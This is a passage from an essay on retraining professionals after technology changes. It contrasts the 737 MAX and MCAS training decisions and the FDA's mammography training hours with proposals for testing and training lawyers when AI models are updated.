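Unlike the AI training rules, this system bases the amount of training on the size of the change and has someone test whether a course works before thousands of people take it.

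### The 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient successor to the 737 NG. Boeing admitted most of what follows about the plane's flight controls in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the Justice Department.

The MAX had larger engines than the NG, and in a sharp, high-speed turn its nose tended to pitch up. Airline flights do not normally include this turn, but the FAA tests for it and could have refused to certify the aircraft. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In June 2015, Boeing employees told the FAA group responsible for pilot training that MCAS could activate only in that turn.

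Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the aircraft's whole speed range, including the low speeds used around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy about the change, but not the training group. In August 2016, the training group provisionally approved Level B training for pilots who already flew the NG. They could do it on a tablet, and the FAA estimated it took about two hours.

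That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them. Neither man corrected the FAA's understanding. The chief technical pilot asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report because, he said, the system operated only outside normal flight. The group agreed, and airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention MCAS either. Prosecutors later charged a former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, with deceiving the FAA, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in 2022, according to an update to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

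Boeing had strong reasons to avoid simulator training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes avoiding it as a design objective of the aircraft. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. Southwest had 34 MAX aircraft when the fleet was grounded, so the total would have been $34 million. In July 2014, two years before the FAA's provisional decision, Boeing announced that NG pilots would need no simulator course.

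Simulators were also scarce. In January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots of the 737. If a session lasted four hours and trained two pilots, and the simulator ran for 20 hours a day, training them all would take 420 days.

According to the House committee, Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature, partly because adding it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. A rule that makes noticeable changes expensive can discourage good changes too.

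### Two crashes and a change of mind

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS, which had activated during the flight, could act on a single sensor measuring the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, so one false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA's training group learned only after this crash that MCAS worked at low speed. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after MCAS activated again, killing all 157 on board. The United States grounded the MAX three days later.

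Fortune (2024) reports that the Lion Air pilots did not know about the MCAS software, while the Ethiopian pilots knew about it but could not control the aircraft. Telling pilots about MCAS was therefore not enough. Boeing had evidence of this as early as 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

It is unclear whether requiring simulator training in 2016 would have prevented the crashes. In 2015, the FAA thought several systems on the MAX would need simulator training, but MCAS was not among them. A course based on what the training group knew then might not have included an MCAS failure.

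The regulators were also slow to require simulator training. In April 2019, after both crashes, Insurance Journal (2019) reported that an FAA board had reviewed Boeing's proposed software fix and concluded that pilots needed more training on MCAS, but not in a simulator. Boeing recommended simulator training in January 2020. That September, the FAA and regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union evaluated the revised procedures and training, using airline pilots with varied experience. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the regulators concluded that MAX pilots needed special training that included a full flight simulator.

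Aviation Week's *FAA Releases Proposed 737 MAX Training Requirements* (2020) describes draft requirements that included five simulator scenarios and a demonstration of MCAS. The final version, in November 2020, made simulator sessions mandatory for all MAX pilots.

Training was only part of the remedy, because the FAA also required Boeing's redesign of MCAS. The new version compares two sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It activates only once each time it detects a high angle of attack, and pilots can always counter it with the control column alone. They therefore no longer have to fight repeated activations caused by one bad sensor.

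The FAA had the final say on whether the MAX needed simulator training, but it depended on Boeing to describe the aircraft. Boeing knew the most about the change and had the most to lose if the FAA considered it significant. The FAA could complete every required step of the evaluation and still reach the wrong answer, because it was working from an outdated description.

Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that a law signed in December 2020 requires the boards to include airline pilots of varying experience when evaluating transport aircraft. This should make it harder to approve training that is adequate only for excellent pilots, though a board still can't test pilots on a function it doesn't know about.

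### Eight hours for a new kind of mammogram

American mammography rules also tie training to equipment, but measure the training in hours. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* requires doctors to have at least eight hours of training in a new "modality", or kind of mammography, before reading its images independently. Technologists who take the images and physicists who survey the equipment have similar eight-hour requirements.

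Doctors must also keep up their experience:

- They must read at least 960 mammograms every two years.
- They must complete or teach 15 credits of continuing education every three years, with at least six in each modality they use.

A doctor who falls short must make up the deficit before reading independently again, and inspectors can check the records each year.

When breast imaging moved from flat 2D images to 3D tomosynthesis, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rules, had to decide what counted as a new modality. It at first treated each manufacturer's 3D system as a separate one, according to Imaging Technology News. A radiologist whose hospital changed suppliers could then need another eight hours of training. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates MQSA guidance for DBT* reports that the FDA later accepted training on any one 3D system, or general 3D training, while encouraging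 extra training on systems with unusual features.

The FDA's change is plausible if most of the skill of reading 3D images carries over between brands. But the training requirement doesn't test whether the skill carries over, because a doctor satisfies it by completing the hours. When the FDA proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register (1996), it acknowledged that there was no national standard or continuing competency test for reading mammograms. The rule resembles New Jersey's technology credit for lawyers in having no test, but it is much more specific about the subject and requires training before use.

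Comparing radiologists' results before and after a move from 2D to 3D would not show whether eight hours of training is enough, because the images change too. Radiologists might find more cancers after a poor course simply because the new images show more. The FDA's change of policy allows a better comparison, between radiologists who switched brands of 3D system under the old rule, with eight hours of new training, and those who switched later without it. If both groups missed cancers and raised false alarms at similar rates in their first months on the new system, the extra training probably added little.

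The trigger also misses some changes that matter. A radiologist who starts using AI software to help her read the same 3D images does not, on a natural reading, need the eight hours of training for a new modality, because the images are still made the same way. Yet in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

### What these rules depend on

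Both sets of rules rely on conditions that general-purpose AI mostly fails to meet.

| What the rules need | In aviation and mammography | With general-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed product | Pilots and radiologists learn a particular aircraft version or kind of image | Developers supersede a model family every six to nine months |
| Announced changes | The maker applies to change an aircraft design, and a clinic applies to add 3D imaging | Performance can change under the same product name |
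| A body that evaluates changes | The FAA's boards, and the FDA | The rules for lawyers and doctors create no such body |
| Simulators or test sets | Flight simulators, and potentially mammograms with known diagnoses | Test sets work for narrow tasks but cover open-ended use poorly |
| Few product types | A pilot or radiologist works with a small number | One chatbot may draft letters, summarise evidence and answer tax questions |

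Firms could partly recreate these conditions. If a developer offers dated versions of a model, a firm can keep using one and train its lawyers on it. This only delays the problem, because developers eventually withdraw old versions.

A firm could also approve a tool only for listed tasks, such as summarising contracts, much as a type rating covers only one type of aircraft. The firm would then know what to test after an update. But it would lose some of the value of a general-purpose tool, and lawyers might use the tool for other tasks anyway.

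Ensuring that changes are announced is harder when a legal research product relies on another company's model, as it may. The developer has to tell the product's maker about a change, the maker has to tell the firm, and the firm has to tell its lawyers. Boeing's disclosure failed with fewer parties involved, when it told one group in the FAA but not another.

Unlike an airline retraining pilots, a law firm doesn't need a multimillion-dollar simulator to show lawyers how a new version of an AI tool fails, because it can run old questions through the tool itself. Someone still has to mark the answers, but thousands of lawyers can practise at once.

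### Training after an AI update

None of the AI rules discussed earlier requires new training when a model changes. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 comes closest. It tells lawyers to keep their understanding of a tool up to date, but they have to notice changes themselves. No regulator or professional body seems to have published a detailed proposal in 2025 or 2026 to tie professionals' AI training or re-testing to model updates, so there is little direct criticism of the idea to assess.

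The mammography rule would be a poor one to copy for AI tools. If a tool's model changed every six to nine months and each change required eight hours of training, a lawyer would need about 11 to 16 hours of training a year for one tool and 32 to 48 for three. New Jersey lawyers now average 12 hours of continuing education a year across all subjects. The tools would also often change again before a lawyer had made much use of what she learned.

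Aviation's graded approach would take less time. Someone would test each new version on the work lawyers give it. If its errors had hardly changed, lawyers would get a short notice, and if it had new weak spots, they would practise on examples of those. If an update raised the share of wrong summaries from 5% to 25%, testing 50 summaries from each version would detect the change about four times in five.

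Small changes are much harder to detect. A tester would need about 2,300 answers from each version to have the same chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. That rise matters if checking is worth the effort only when the error rate is above about 1%. A test that found no change would not justify telling lawyers to stop checking.

Who runs the test matters as much as how large it is. A company selling a legal research tool would have an incentive much like Boeing's, since customers would prefer updates that required no training. It might call a large change minor or, worse, avoid an improvement that would require a course. Law firms also have a reason to avoid training, because they can't bill clients for the time.

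A bar association or court system could test the main tools for all its lawyers. Marking 200 answers at $50 each would cost $10,000 per update, or $1 per lawyer if 10,000 lawyers shared the cost, while a firm of five would pay $2,000 per lawyer to do it alone. But a tool that summarises the association's sample contracts well might still do badly on a small firm's immigration files, so lawyers doing unusual work would need to run some tests of their own.
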